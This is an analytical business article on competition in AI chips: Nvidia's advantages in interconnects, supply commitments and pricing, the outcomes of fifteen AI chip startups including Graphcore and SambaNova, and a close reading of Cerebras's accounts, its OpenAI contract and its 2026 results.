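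In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models. The site is used by 18 million developers, and Hugging Face's software currently supports several companies' chips. If Nvidia made sure new models always ran best on its own GPUs, the purchase could strengthen its position among smaller customers just as AI weakens CUDA's hold. But openly neglecting rival chips would be risky, because developers could move to another site.

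### Why a faster chip can make a slower rack

The chips that run a large model have to keep exchanging results, so a rival with a faster chip but slower links than Nvidia's NVLink could still have a slower system.

Suppose an Nvidia rack takes 10 milliseconds to produce a token, spending 6 on calculation and reading memory and 4 on exchanging data between chips. A rival's chip calculates and reads memory twice as fast, taking 3 milliseconds. The rival's rack would take 7 milliseconds in total if its links were as fast as Nvidia's, but 11 if they were half as fast, and the buyer would then be better off with Nvidia.

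The buyer also has to get the system working. Blackwood says the amount of useful work a customer gets increasingly depends on factors including rack power, cooling, software and utilisation. According to Kerravala, the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. Few startups have installed enough systems to promise a similarly fast deployment, and a month's delay is expensive for a customer who has already paid for the building and the electricity.

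Nvidia leads in complete systems, but rivals can copy much of what it has built, as AMD is trying to do with Helios. AMD, Intel, Broadcom and others also back UALink, an open standard for linking accelerators. Its first version, released in April 2025, supports up to 1,024 accelerators. Google has been connecting thousands of its own chips for years.

Some specialised chips need fewer links to other chips. Cerebras, for example, keeps most of the traffic inside a wafer. Small models may also need few links, because they can fit on a single GPU or a few cards. NVLink is most valuable for very large models that serve many users, and the biggest customers spend most of their money on these models.

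### Reserving the supply of chips and memory

A startup could design a better chip and still be unable to make enough of it. Nvidia's purchase commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, and Kress said its supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. Adding Nvidia's commitments to customers brings the total to $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

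The $390 billion in commitments could cover nearly two years of production at the rate implied by Nvidia's fiscal 2028 forecast. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% that year. That would bring it to roughly $740 billion. At a gross margin of 72.5%, making the products would cost about $204 billion.

Much of the money is for memory. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported that Nvidia had committed up to $160 billion to memory alone, including an agreement with SK hynix. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and orders this large give them good reason to serve Nvidia first.

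Nvidia also takes much of TSMC's advanced packaging. Morgan Stanley estimated in mid-2025 that Nvidia would use about 60% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging in 2026, and AMD about 11%. Nvidia has since announced plans to expand production with Amkor, Ibiden and four other suppliers.

Scarcity also gives Nvidia influence over its customers. In 2024 Jonathan Ross, who then ran Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that companies were afraid to be seen talking to Groq in case Nvidia delayed their orders. Ross was a competitor and offered no proof. Kress says that all customers pay the same prices and that Nvidia allocates chips mainly by whether a customer has the money and a data centre ready. Even if that is true, customers who suspect otherwise may hesitate to order from a rival.

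The commitments could become a burden if demand fell, because Nvidia would still have to pay for much of what it had ordered. In the quarter to April 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge after US restrictions on selling its H20 chip to China left it with unwanted stock and purchase obligations. Its commitments are far larger now. Nvidia has also given guarantees totalling $118 billion, some of them for newer cloud companies. These take effect only under certain conditions, but customers are most likely to need them in a downturn, when Nvidia could least afford the expense.

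Startups can avoid part of the problem by designing chips that don't need HBM, as Cerebras and d-Matrix have done. But they still need a factory, and those that use TSMC must compete with much larger customers for its attention.

### A new generation every year

Nvidia began selling Vera Rubin in 2026 and plans to follow it with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. A startup that takes three years to develop a chip therefore has to beat an Nvidia product that does not exist when the startup begins work.

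Bill Dally estimates that Nvidia's chips became 1,000 times faster at inference in ten years, or roughly twice as fast every year. If that continued, Nvidia's chip would be eight times faster after three years. A startup that took three years to deliver a chip and wanted it to be twice as fast as Nvidia's would have to aim for 16 times the speed of the Nvidia chip on sale when it began. If it delivered a year late, Nvidia's chip would be just as fast.

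Nvidia may not keep up that pace, because many of its past gains came from changes it cannot repeat, such as using numbers with fewer bits. A startup can also choose a task that GPUs do badly and outperform them by far more than a factor of two. Groq and Cerebras did this with decode, and they kept their advantage in serving a single user through several generations of faster GPUs.

Rental prices for older Nvidia GPUs have so far risen despite yearly releases, which gives buyers less reason to fear that their GPUs will quickly become worthless. Kress told investors that customers were renewing long-term rentals of Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Rental prices for the B300, a Blackwell GPU, had risen more than 60% since its launch. The price of tokens had fallen by almost 60% since May, which she argued had increased demand for computing.

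High rental prices make Nvidia's chips cheaper to own. If a cloud company pays 100 for a GPU and expects to recover 40 from renting it out after the first contract ends, the first contract has to cover only 60. Lenders can make the same calculation from rental prices. They have much less evidence about what a startup's chip will be worth in four years, especially if the startup might not exist by then. But today's rental prices reflect a shortage, and they could fall quickly once it ends.

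The schedule also depends on good decisions about what to build. Kerravala thinks Nvidia has shown that it can carry out existing plans without Huang, but has yet to show who will choose its direction. Investors had worried about this too, and Nvidia's shares fell more than 36% in the month before the results (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Huang largely planned the products due in the next two years, so any decline in judgement would probably not show until later.

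### How far could Nvidia cut its prices?

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that costs it 25 to make sells for 100. Suppose a rival has a chip with the same performance and needs a 40% margin to pay for research and staff. It can sell at 100 if each chip costs no more than 60 to make. If Nvidia halved its price to 50, the rival would have to make each chip for no more than 30 to match that price. Nvidia would still earn 25 on each sale, a margin of 50%.

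| Nvidia's price | Nvidia's profit per chip | Nvidia's margin | Most the rival can spend per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 60 |
| 80 | 55 | 69% | 48 |
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 30 |

In practice the rival has even less room, because customers want compensation for changing their software and taking a risk on a new supplier. If they insist on paying 20% less than Nvidia charges, then after Nvidia's price cut the rival can charge only 40 and spend only 24 on making the chip. That is less than Nvidia spends, and the rival would probably have smaller orders and worse terms from suppliers.

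But halving the price would cost Nvidia two-thirds of its profit on every chip, including those it sold to customers who had no intention of leaving. The cut would make sense only if Nvidia would otherwise lose more than two-thirds of its sales. Even a cut from 100 to 80 would make sense only if Nvidia would otherwise lose more than 27% of its sales. If a rival threatened to take a tenth of its sales, Nvidia would earn more by keeping its price and letting those customers go.

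Nvidia's high prices therefore leave room for small competitors. The risk for investors in those competitors is that Nvidia could cut prices once one of them grew large enough to threaten it. Nvidia could also offer discounts only to customers who were about to leave, but that would be hard to combine with the uniform pricing Kress described and might interest antitrust regulators. Kress said Nvidia was confident in its prices but did not rule out changing them in response to competition.

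Price cuts work much less well against a chip that is clearly better. If Nvidia's chip sold for 100, customers might pay up to 200 for one twice as fast. The rival could then spend 120 on each chip, or 60 if Nvidia halved its price. If the faster chip used no more electricity, it would be worth even more, because customers would need fewer buildings and less power for the same work. A rival can probably survive a price war if it has a large lead, rather than a small one, on work that customers value.

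### How Nvidia earns money from rivals' chips

In May 2025 Nvidia introduced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own processors to its systems. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia Is Funding the Chip Startup Built to Beat It* (2026) describes how a rival's accelerator fits in:

1. The rival designs its chip to communicate over NVLink, so that many of them can work together inside one rack.
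2. The chips go into MGX, Nvidia's standard design for a liquid-cooled rack.
3. Nvidia's Vera CPUs, network cards and BlueField processors handle the work around the accelerators.
4. Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet equipment, connects the racks to each other.

A startup that uses NVLink Fusion saves years of engineering and avoids building a fast chip with slow links. Nvidia can still sell most of the surrounding equipment when a customer chooses another company's accelerator. NVLink Fusion partners include Intel, Qualcomm, Fujitsu and MediaTek, and Amazon is designing its next Trainium chip to work with it.

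Nvidia earns less from selling the equipment around a rival's accelerators than from selling a complete rack of its own. Suppose the equipment brings it a profit of 15 and a full rack brings 75. Nvidia then gains 15 from each customer who would otherwise have bought nothing from it, but loses 60 from each one who would otherwise have bought a full rack. To break even, it would need four new customers for every one who gave up a full rack. Nvidia does much better during a shortage, since it can sell the GPUs that customer didn't buy to someone else.

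Nvidia has also formed partnerships with startups to use their chips alongside its GPUs. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia expands alliance strategy as AI chip ecosystem shifts toward collaboration*, reports a collaboration with d-Matrix that followed a similar one with SambaNova. The startup's chip can speed up decode while Nvidia's GPUs do the rest. Parasail, a company that runs models for others, began using d-Matrix's Corsair cards with Nvidia GPUs in July. It says the combination generates tokens up to 10 times faster and is up to three times as energy-efficient. These are best-case figures from a company promoting its own service, but Parasail's use of both chips shows that a customer can buy a specialised chip without giving up its GPUs.

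Nvidia and d-Matrix have since become closer. In September they announced that Raptor, d-Matrix's next accelerator, would use NVLink Fusion and fit into MGX racks. In October The Information reported that Nvidia planned to invest in d-Matrix in a funding round that would value the startup at about $5 billion, up from $2 billion in November 2025. A 5% stake, for example, would cost $250 million, about what Nvidia earned in net profit every eight and a half hours in its October quarter.

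Nvidia already owns part of Intel. An investment in d-Matrix would give Nvidia a share of the gains if Raptor succeeded, as well as income from the racks around the chip. The investment would also give a potential rival a reason to keep its products compatible with Nvidia's. d-Matrix could also benefit, since it would get money, an established rack design and access to customers who might never have considered buying its chip separately. But it would depend on a competitor for the links between its chips, and Nvidia could change the terms or improve its own LPU.

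Raptor is due only in the fourth quarter of 2027, but Nexithon Technologies sees a 65% chance that a rival's inference chip will be shipping in volume inside a mainstream Nvidia rack by the end of that year. That seems high, because large cloud companies test new hardware for months before they order it in quantity, and by Nexithon's own account they have not yet started.

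## What became of the AI chip startups and their investors?

d-Matrix may never take much business from Nvidia, but its earlier investors will have roughly doubled their money on paper if the company raises new funds at about $5 billion. Other startups have built good chips and paid their investors little or nothing.

### Fifteen startups since 2010

The table covers fifteen of the best-known firms. Most of the sums come from company announcements or press reports, so they are approximate.

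| Startup | Founded | Money raised | Highest valuation or sale price | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave Computing | about 2010 | over $200 million | not public | Bankrupt in 2020 |
| Annapurna Labs | 2011 | not public | about $350 million | Sold to Amazon in 2015 |
| Mythic | 2012 | about $300 million | not public | Private, after running out of money in 2022 |
| Nervana | 2014 | about $25 million | about $400 million | Sold to Intel in 2016 |
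| Cerebras | 2015 | about $2.8 billion before listing | about $60 billion at listing | Listed in 2026 |
| Graphcore | 2016 | about $700 million | $2.8 billion | Sold to SoftBank in 2024 for less than it had raised |
| Groq | 2016 | about $1.8 billion before the deal | $6.9 billion | Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its leaders in 2025, for $17 billion |
| Habana | 2016 | about $120 million | about $2 billion | Sold to Intel in 2019 |
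| Tenstorrent | 2016 | about $2.5 billion | $6.2 billion | Private |
| SambaNova | 2017 | about $2.5 billion | $11 billion | Private |
| Untether AI | 2018 | over $150 million | not public | Closed in 2025 |
| d-Matrix | 2019 | about $430 million | $2 billion, with talks near $5 billion | Private |
| Etched | 2022 | at least $1.8 billion | $21 billion | Private |
| MatX | 2022 | about $600 million | several billion dollars | Private |
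| Positron | 2023 | over $300 million | over $1 billion | Private |

Sorted by outcome, the fifteen divide as follows:

- Failure: 2 (Wave Computing and Untether AI)
- Sale for less than the money raised: 1 (Graphcore)
- Sale at a profit: 3 (Annapurna Labs, Nervana and Habana)
- Licence-and-hire deal: 1 (Groq)
- Stock-market listing: 1 (Cerebras)
- Still private: 7

Two of these labels are debatable. AMD hired a team of Untether's engineers for an undisclosed sum as the company closed, which resembles a very small licence-and-hire deal. Mythic would have counted as a failure if new investors had not rescued it in 2023.

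Buyers have paid about $20 billion for five of these firms or their technology, including the $17 billion Nvidia paid for Groq. Intel and Amazon paid most of the rest. Apart from Cerebras's listing, investors in AI chip startups have therefore made nearly all their realised gains by selling to large companies already in the chip or cloud business.

All three profitable sales happened by 2019, within about four years of each firm's founding. None of the three firms had needed to raise much money or win many customers. Nervana's investors did well because Intel believed in the chip, and they were paid long before Intel gave up on it.

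### Why the counts are weak evidence

The table covers only fifteen famous firms. Firms become famous partly by raising a lot of money, so the table probably makes AI chip startups look more successful than they are. Jon Peddie Research counts about 150 companies developing more than 200 AI chip designs, according to 虎嗅网. Even that count leaves out firms that have already closed, some before announcing a chip.

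Most of the money is also in firms whose outcome is unknown. The seven private companies have raised more than $8 billion of the roughly $14 billion in the table. One of them, Tenstorrent, held takeover talks this year with companies including Intel and Qualcomm, but its chief executive, Jim Keller, said it chose to raise money instead, as Dina (2026) reports in *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks*.

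Private valuations are a poor guide to what a company would sell for. In December 2020 investors paid $222 million for new shares amounting to about 8% of Graphcore. Multiplying the price of those shares by the total number of shares gave a valuation of $2.8 billion, but nobody had offered that much for the whole company. New investors also usually receive preference shares, which are worth more than the founders' and employees' shares because their holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Valuing every share at the price of the new ones therefore overstates the value of the company.

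Etched's valuation has risen especially fast. It doubled in seven months to $10.3 billion in July 2026 (Dina, 2026), and less than a month later it was $21 billion. *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026) reports that Jane Street, Etched's first customer, also led the August round. By then Etched had delivered one rack and signed contracts worth more than $1 billion. Jane Street tested the hardware before putting it to work, so its order is evidence that the system is useful. But Jane Street also owns shares in Etched, so it gains if its order raises the valuation. Orders from customers without shares would be more convincing.

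### Listings in China

Several Chinese AI chip firms have listed since late 2025. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and their shares rose by about 425% and 700% respectively on the first day. Biren listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In September investors applied for 6,000 times as many Enflame shares as were on offer, and the price rose 180% on the first day, as Rao (2026) reports in *Chip competition heats up for Nvidia*.

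These listings are weak evidence of whether a startup can compete with Nvidia. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and the Chinese government encourages companies to buy domestic ones, so customers have few alternatives. Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren also make GPUs, so their success would not show that specialised chips are profitable. The firms themselves did not receive the first-day gains. Enflame's 180% rise means it sold its new shares for little more than a third of what buyers were willing to pay that day.

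### Who got paid, and what survived

Investors can do well even if the technology does not survive or the firm stops earning money from it. The eight companies with a known outcome differ widely in these respects.

| Startup | Did investors get their money back? | Is the technology still in use? | Does the business still earn money from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave Computing | Probably very little | No | No |
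| Annapurna Labs | Yes, with a profit | Yes, its team designs Amazon's chips | Yes, as part of Amazon |
| Nervana | Yes, many times over | No | No |
| Habana | Yes, many times over | Yes, but Intel is moving away from it | A little, as part of Intel |
| Graphcore | Most of it, for those with preference shares | Uncertain | Little sign of it |
| Groq | Yes, many times over | Yes, in Nvidia's LPX racks | Yes, as a cloud service |
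| Untether AI | Probably very little | No | No |
| Cerebras | Yes, at the listing price | Yes | Yes |

Intel paid about 16 times what Nervana had raised and stopped work on Nervana's chips within four years. The investors' return was lower than 16 times because founders and employees also owned shares. Annapurna did best in all three respects, but it was designing networking and storage chips when Amazon bought it. It developed AI chips later, with Amazon as a guaranteed customer.

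Groq's technology has survived better than its chip business, since Groq now plans to buy its chips from Nvidia. Axios reported that Groq would pass Nvidia's payment on to its shareholders in instalments. This would be a great success for an investor, but not for a customer hoping for an independent alternative to Nvidia.

### What went wrong at Graphcore?

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles started planning Graphcore in 2012 and founded the company in 2016. *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (Toon, 2026) lists the main ideas behind Graphcore's chip, the intelligence processing unit (IPU): many small cores with circuits for multiplying matrices, and as much on-chip memory as possible. The first version had more than 1,200 cores and went to Microsoft in 2018.

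In each round, every core on Graphcore's chip calculates with data from its own memory, waits for the others to finish, and then exchanges results with them. Different cores can run different instructions, whereas a GPU is fastest when neighbouring threads do the same thing. This flexibility helps with sparse networks, in which many weights are zero and the remaining work is irregular. Graphcore's early investors included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and two founders of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, according to Jon Peddie Research.

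But the models that became popular were mostly large and dense. Graphcore's 2020 chip had 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, so a system with 16 chips had 14.4 gigabytes, too little even for the 16 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3 8B. An IPU could also use ordinary memory outside the chip, but then it lost much of the speed that justified buying it. An analysis by xpu.pub (2024) found that the IPU beat Nvidia's chips of the time on some workloads but was not significantly better overall, and that its software was less complete. Buyers therefore had little reason to switch.

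Graphcore also depended heavily on Microsoft. The two companies announced a deal for Microsoft's cloud in 2019, and that year Toon forecast $1 billion in revenue for 2024, according to BeBeez. The deal had ended by October 2022, UKTN reported in *Graphcore loses Microsoft deal as key investors write down stake value* (2022). Graphcore's 2022 revenue was $2.7 million, down 46%, and its pre-tax loss was about $205 million.

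Smaller customers could not replace Microsoft. One of them, a young cloud company called HyperAI, ordered a 16-chip system in April 2022. Its chief executive told Data Center Dynamics that the system did not ship until August and arrived wrongly configured, which delayed the launch of HyperAI's service until December.

By then Graphcore was running short of money. It cut jobs and closed its offices in Norway, Japan and South Korea. In accounts published in September 2023, it warned that it might not survive without new funding. At the time, Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand in the boom that followed ChatGPT.

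Toon blamed Graphcore's lack of scale, saying it had grown to 500 people but was competing with companies that had tens of thousands. Former employees blamed poor decisions about technology and sales, according to Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024). Both explanations have some truth, but Toon's is incomplete. More money would have paid for better software and perhaps a new chip, but Graphcore had already raised about $700 million and still had very few customers. SambaNova, which also began with a chip that relied on fast on-chip memory, added HBM in 2023, when models had outgrown its earlier design.

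SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024 for an undisclosed price. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore* cites a report of $400 million. Nigel Toon, Graphcore's chief executive, said reports of $500 million were inaccurate. People who spoke to Sifted said the price was less than investors had put into the company.

Who lost out depended on the preference shares. Molten Ventures, which first invested in 2016, received $26 million, according to Alliance News. Edison Group calculated in *Molten Ventures* that this was 0.9 times the firm's investment. Another fund, Chrysalis, expected about $56 million. Employees with ordinary shares or options received nothing, though Toon said he would receive a payout.

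Graphcore has grown under SoftBank to nearly 1,000 employees, with new offices in Texas and India. SoftBank invested another $457 million in April 2026, according to Digital Today, which may be about as much as it paid for the company. SoftBank has also been planning its own AI processors, named Izanagi, which may use Graphcore's IPU design. Neither founder remains to lead that work, since Knowles has left and Toon stepped down in July.

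### How SambaNova recovered

In January 2026 SambaNova looked as though it might go the same way. Rodrigo Liang and two Stanford professors, Kunle Olukotun and Christopher Ré, founded the company in 2017 to build machines for both training and inference. In 2021 it raised $676 million at a valuation of more than $5 billion and called itself the world's best-funded AI startup.

The market for training chips was difficult to enter. Few laboratories train large models, and most had built their software around Nvidia's GPUs. As good open models appeared, other companies had less reason to train their own. In April 2025 SambaNova cut about 15% of its staff and turned to inference.

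Later that year Intel offered to buy SambaNova for $1.6 billion including debt, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This was about a third of its 2021 valuation. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was also SambaNova's chairman and an early investor. An Intel spokesperson said Tan took no part in discussions about the companies' later collaboration, according to Techstrong IT. The takeover talks stalled, and in January SambaNova was seeking $300 million to $500 million from other investors, according to Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026).

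SambaNova raised $350 million in February from investors including Intel's venture-capital arm. Intel also agreed to help sell joint products through its sales channels, according to CRN's *Intel Inks 'Multiyear' AI Inference Deal With SambaNova After Acquisition Talks End*. On the same day, SambaNova introduced the SN50 chip, with SoftBank as its first customer. In April, Intel and SambaNova presented a design that uses GPUs for prefill, SambaNova's chips for decode and Intel's Xeon CPUs to run the system (TechInsights' *It Takes Two to Samba*, 2026).

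Intel got a decode chip to offer its customers without buying the company. SambaNova got money and a sales force and stayed independent, so it could also work with Nvidia. An addition to Nvidia's chips is much easier to sell than a complete alternative to them. In 中财网's *AI芯片新贵SambaNova融资10亿 估值飙至110亿美元* (2026), Liang says that adding SambaNova's chips to Nvidia's makes decode five to ten times faster and frees the GPUs for other work.

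In July 2026 SambaNova raised $1 billion at a valuation of $11 billion, about five times its valuation a few months earlier (Dina, 2026). Intel's earlier offer for the company, which did not lead to a purchase, now looks low. SambaNova (2026) also named JPMorganChase as a new customer that would run the chips in the bank's own data centres.

It is harder to tell how much the business itself improved. SambaNova does not publish its revenue, and one large bank does not explain a fivefold rise in value. Cerebras had gone public in the meantime, and its shares had at one point risen 68%, so investors had a new and much higher price to compare SambaNova with. Some of the deals SambaNova has announced since are small. In November a Texas supercomputing centre tripled the size of its SambaNova system, with support from a $5 million government award, according to SambaNova (2026).

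The gains also depend heavily on when an investor bought. Investors paid $676 million in 2021 for about 13% of the company. If the two rounds in 2026 diluted that stake proportionally, it fell to about 10%, worth $1.1 billion. That is a paper gain of 65% in just over five years, or about 10% a year, although the headline valuation more than doubled. By the same calculation, the stakes bought in February 2026 were worth about 4.5 times their purchase price five months later. Neither group has been able to sell at these prices on a public market.

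### Why sell tokens instead of chips?

SambaNova, Groq and Cerebras all began by selling hardware, but in 2024 each opened a cloud service that let developers send prompts to a model and pay by the token. SambaNova still sells chips and complete systems as well, but Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, said in 2024 that Groq no longer sold hardware. Graphcore was also turning towards the cloud before it was sold, according to Sumability's *British AI Chipmaker Graphcore Faces Uncertain Future After Revenue Plunge*.

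A cloud service removes most of the obstacles that keep customers with Nvidia. A developer who buys tokens often only has to change a web address and a password, and can change them back the next day. The startup's engineers do the difficult work of adapting each model, and can concentrate on a few popular ones.

The service also suits SRAM-based chips, because thousands of small customers can share the hundreds of chips that a large model may need.

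But the startup now has to pay for the hardware. Suppose a system costs $6 million to make. The startup can sell it for $10 million and make $4 million at once, or keep it and earn $3 million a year from tokens after paying for electricity and space. Over four years that comes to $12 million, a profit of $6 million, but the first two years only recover the cost.

The wait costs more as the startup grows. If the startup builds 10 systems in the first year and doubles the number every year, it builds 80 in the fourth. If it pays for each year's systems in January and receives its income in December, a startup that sells its systems is at most $200 million short of cash, at the start of the fourth year. One that keeps them is $570 million short, before paying for any research or staff.

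The startup also takes on the risk that token prices will fall, most of which a startup that sells hardware leaves to its customers. If income from each system drops by a quarter every year, it totals only $8.2 million over the four years, and selling the system would have been more profitable. By Kress's figures, token prices fell much faster than that in 2026.

This helps to explain why the recent funding rounds are so large, though hardware makers need plenty of capital too. Tenstorrent is raising $1.5 billion partly to mass-produce its servers and sell them worldwide, according to Move the Needle's *Tenstorrent raises $1.5bn to scale its alternative to Nvidia's AI computing* (2026). The investment firm Coatue has been in talks to set up a joint venture worth billions of dollars to finance MatX, a startup founded by two former Google engineers, according to The Information's *Coatue, MatX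 in Talks on New Multibillion Chip-Financing Venture*.

Tenstorrent also earns money by licensing its designs to companies that build their own chips, including Samsung and LG, and the licensees pay for manufacturing. Keller also says that Tenstorrent can take orders too small to interest its bigger rivals. This is close to the kind of foothold Christensen had in mind, and few of the other startups describe their market this way. But small orders will have to bring in a lot of revenue to justify Tenstorrent's $6.2 billion valuation.

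## Can Cerebras last as an independent company?

Most AI chip startups keep their accounts private, but Cerebras has had to publish them since it listed on Nasdaq in May 2026. Its wafer-sized processor is one of the fastest machines for decode, so its accounts are the best public evidence of whether a startup can profit from speed.

Cerebras has enough cash to survive for several years. It does not yet make an operating profit, and most of its expected revenue depends on OpenAI, which has also lent it money and can acquire more than a tenth of its shares.

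### Growth and losses up to 2025

The prospectus that Cerebras issued for its listing describes very fast growth from a small base.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $24.6 million | $78.7 million | $290.3 million | $510.0 million |
| Gross margin | 12% | 33% | 42% | 39% |

Cerebras's revenue rose 76% in 2025, but its operating loss grew from $101.4 million to $145.9 million. It spent $243.3 million on research and development, more than its gross profit.

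Cerebras's gross margin slipped in 2025 because of its cloud business. The margin on hardware rose from 35% to 43%, while the margin on cloud and other services fell from 61% to 30%. Cerebras was installing machines and renting data centres for its new inference service, and it incurred those costs before most of the income came in.

### Why reports of the 2025 profit differ

Despite the operating loss, Cerebras reported a net profit for 2025. The figure is $237.8 million in some reports and $87.9 million in others. CNBC used the lower figure, according to Claw Times.

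Cerebras's prospectus reports net income of $237.8 million, of which $87.9 million was attributable to ordinary shareholders. To calculate earnings per share, accountants allocated the other $150.0 million to "participating securities", mainly preference shares with a right to a portion of any dividends. Those preference shares became ordinary shares at the listing, so the distinction no longer matters much.

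Both figures include an accounting gain of $363.3 million, so neither reflects how well the business did. Cerebras had agreed to sell shares to G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, at a fixed price. As the shares became more valuable, this agreement became a larger liability, and Cerebras recorded a loss of $401.3 million on it in 2024. The agreement ended in 2025, which removed the liability and produced a gain on paper but no cash. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* attributes the whole profit to this change.

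Cerebras reported its first large profit in 2025, but without the G42 item it would have lost about $80 million in 2024 and $125 million in 2025.

### Two linked customers in Abu Dhabi

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, accounted for 62% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, and G42 for another 24%. The prospectus treats the two as related parties, so 86% of revenue, or about $439 million, came from one connected group. In 2024, G42 alone accounted for 85%.

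Revenue from all other customers grew at least 60%, from at most $44 million in 2024 to about $71 million in 2025. That revenue was still far too little to support a company of this size.

Cerebras also issued warrants to G42, which used them in early 2026 to buy 3.5 million shares at one cent each. At the listing price, those shares were worth $650 million, more than Cerebras's 2025 revenue from G42 and MBZUAI combined.

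Cerebras first filed to go public in September 2024, but a US national-security review of G42's planned investment delayed the listing. The company withdrew the filing in October 2025 without setting a price, and filed again on 17 April 2026, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). By then it had signed a much larger customer.

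### The OpenAI contract

In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras for more than $20 billion. Cerebras will deliver it in stages between 2026 and 2028, and OpenAI will pay for each stage for three or four years. OpenAI has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. It also has an option to order another 1.25 gigawatts for delivery by the end of 2030.

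OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion at 6% interest to help it expand. If Cerebras repays the loan in computing instead of cash, OpenAI waives the interest. OpenAI also received warrants to buy up to 33.4 million shares for about $334 in total. Making the loan entitled it to 4.5 million of those shares, worth $825 million at the listing price.

The contract also carries risks for Cerebras. If Cerebras misses delivery dates or its service fails too often, OpenAI can cancel part or all of it, and Cerebras might then have to repay the loan at once. An exclusivity clause stops Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors, which makes it harder to find other large customers.

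### The listing and the share price

Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 each and raised $5.55 billion, far more than the $2 billion Renaissance Capital had expected a month earlier. At that price, the outstanding shares were worth just under $40 billion. Including staff options, unvested shares and warrants, the total was about $57 billion. The price briefly reached $386.34 on 14 May, the first day of trading.

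By 4 December, Cerebras's share price had fallen to $105.36, 43% below the listing price. The shares lost almost 18% that day, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its target for the quarter (Prior, 2026, *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*).

Three days earlier, Cerebras and Nvidia had announced a partnership in which Nvidia's GPUs process prompts and Cerebras's systems generate the tokens. The news pushed Cerebras's shares up sharply, but worries about OpenAI's finances soon outweighed it.

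### What the warrants cost

The simplest way to estimate the cost of OpenAI's warrants is to divide the value of all 33.4 million shares by the $20 billion contract. That gives 31 cents per dollar of revenue at the listing price, and 18 cents at the latest price.

This overstates the cost, because OpenAI gets all the shares only if it buys the full two gigawatts. About 10 million shares depend on the loan and on either Cerebras's market value exceeding $40 billion or OpenAI having paid it a certain amount in fees. The other 23.4 million become available as Cerebras delivers capacity. The second row of the table assumes that these shares become available in proportion to the megawatts delivered, and the third row assumes that OpenAI pays the same price per megawatt for the extra capacity.

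| Shares counted | Revenue counted | Cost per dollar at $185 | Cost per dollar at $105.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 33.4 million | $20 billion, for 750 megawatts | 31 cents | 18 cents |
| 18.8 million, for the signed contract only | $20 billion, for 750 megawatts | 17 cents | 10 cents |
| All 33.4 million | $53 billion, for 2 gigawatts | 12 cents | 7 cents |

The second row is the best estimate for the contract OpenAI has signed. Cerebras kept 39 cents of each dollar of revenue as gross profit in 2025, so giving up 10 to 17 cents is a steep discount. Existing shareholders bear the cost, as they do with AMD's warrants.

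A lower share price makes the warrants less expensive for those shareholders, but it also gives customers less reason to order more. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has warrants for 2.7 million shares at $100 each, most of which depend on large future purchases. AWS would have gained $85 a share at the listing price and would now gain about $5.

### How slowly the contracts become revenue

At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted work still to deliver. Claw Times reports that the company expected only 15% of it, about $3.7 billion, to become revenue in 2026 and 2027 combined. That leaves about $20.9 billion for 2028 and later.

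The delay follows from the OpenAI contract. If Cerebras delivers the last stage late in 2028 and OpenAI pays for it for four years, some of the revenue will arrive in 2032. The contract is worth about $27 million per megawatt, or $7 million to $9 million per megawatt a year. Cerebras would therefore earn $5 billion to $7 billion a year, but only once it has built all 750 megawatts.

Morgan Stanley projects that Cerebras will have revenue of $8 billion in 2028, according to Sacra. If much of OpenAI's capacity arrives during that year, Cerebras would need several billion dollars from other customers to reach this figure. Morgan Stanley also helped sell Cerebras's shares to the public, so its forecast deserves some scepticism.

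Cerebras's contracted work barely grew between the end of June and the end of September, from $25.4 billion to $26 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, notes the concern that recent deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft are small. But Cerebras signed the Microsoft deal about a month before its 12 November results, so the September figure probably doesn't include it.

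### The third quarter of 2026

Cerebras now earns most of its revenue from cloud services. The quarterly figures, in millions of dollars, come from GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*, Sacra, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
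| Cloud and other services | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Total revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |

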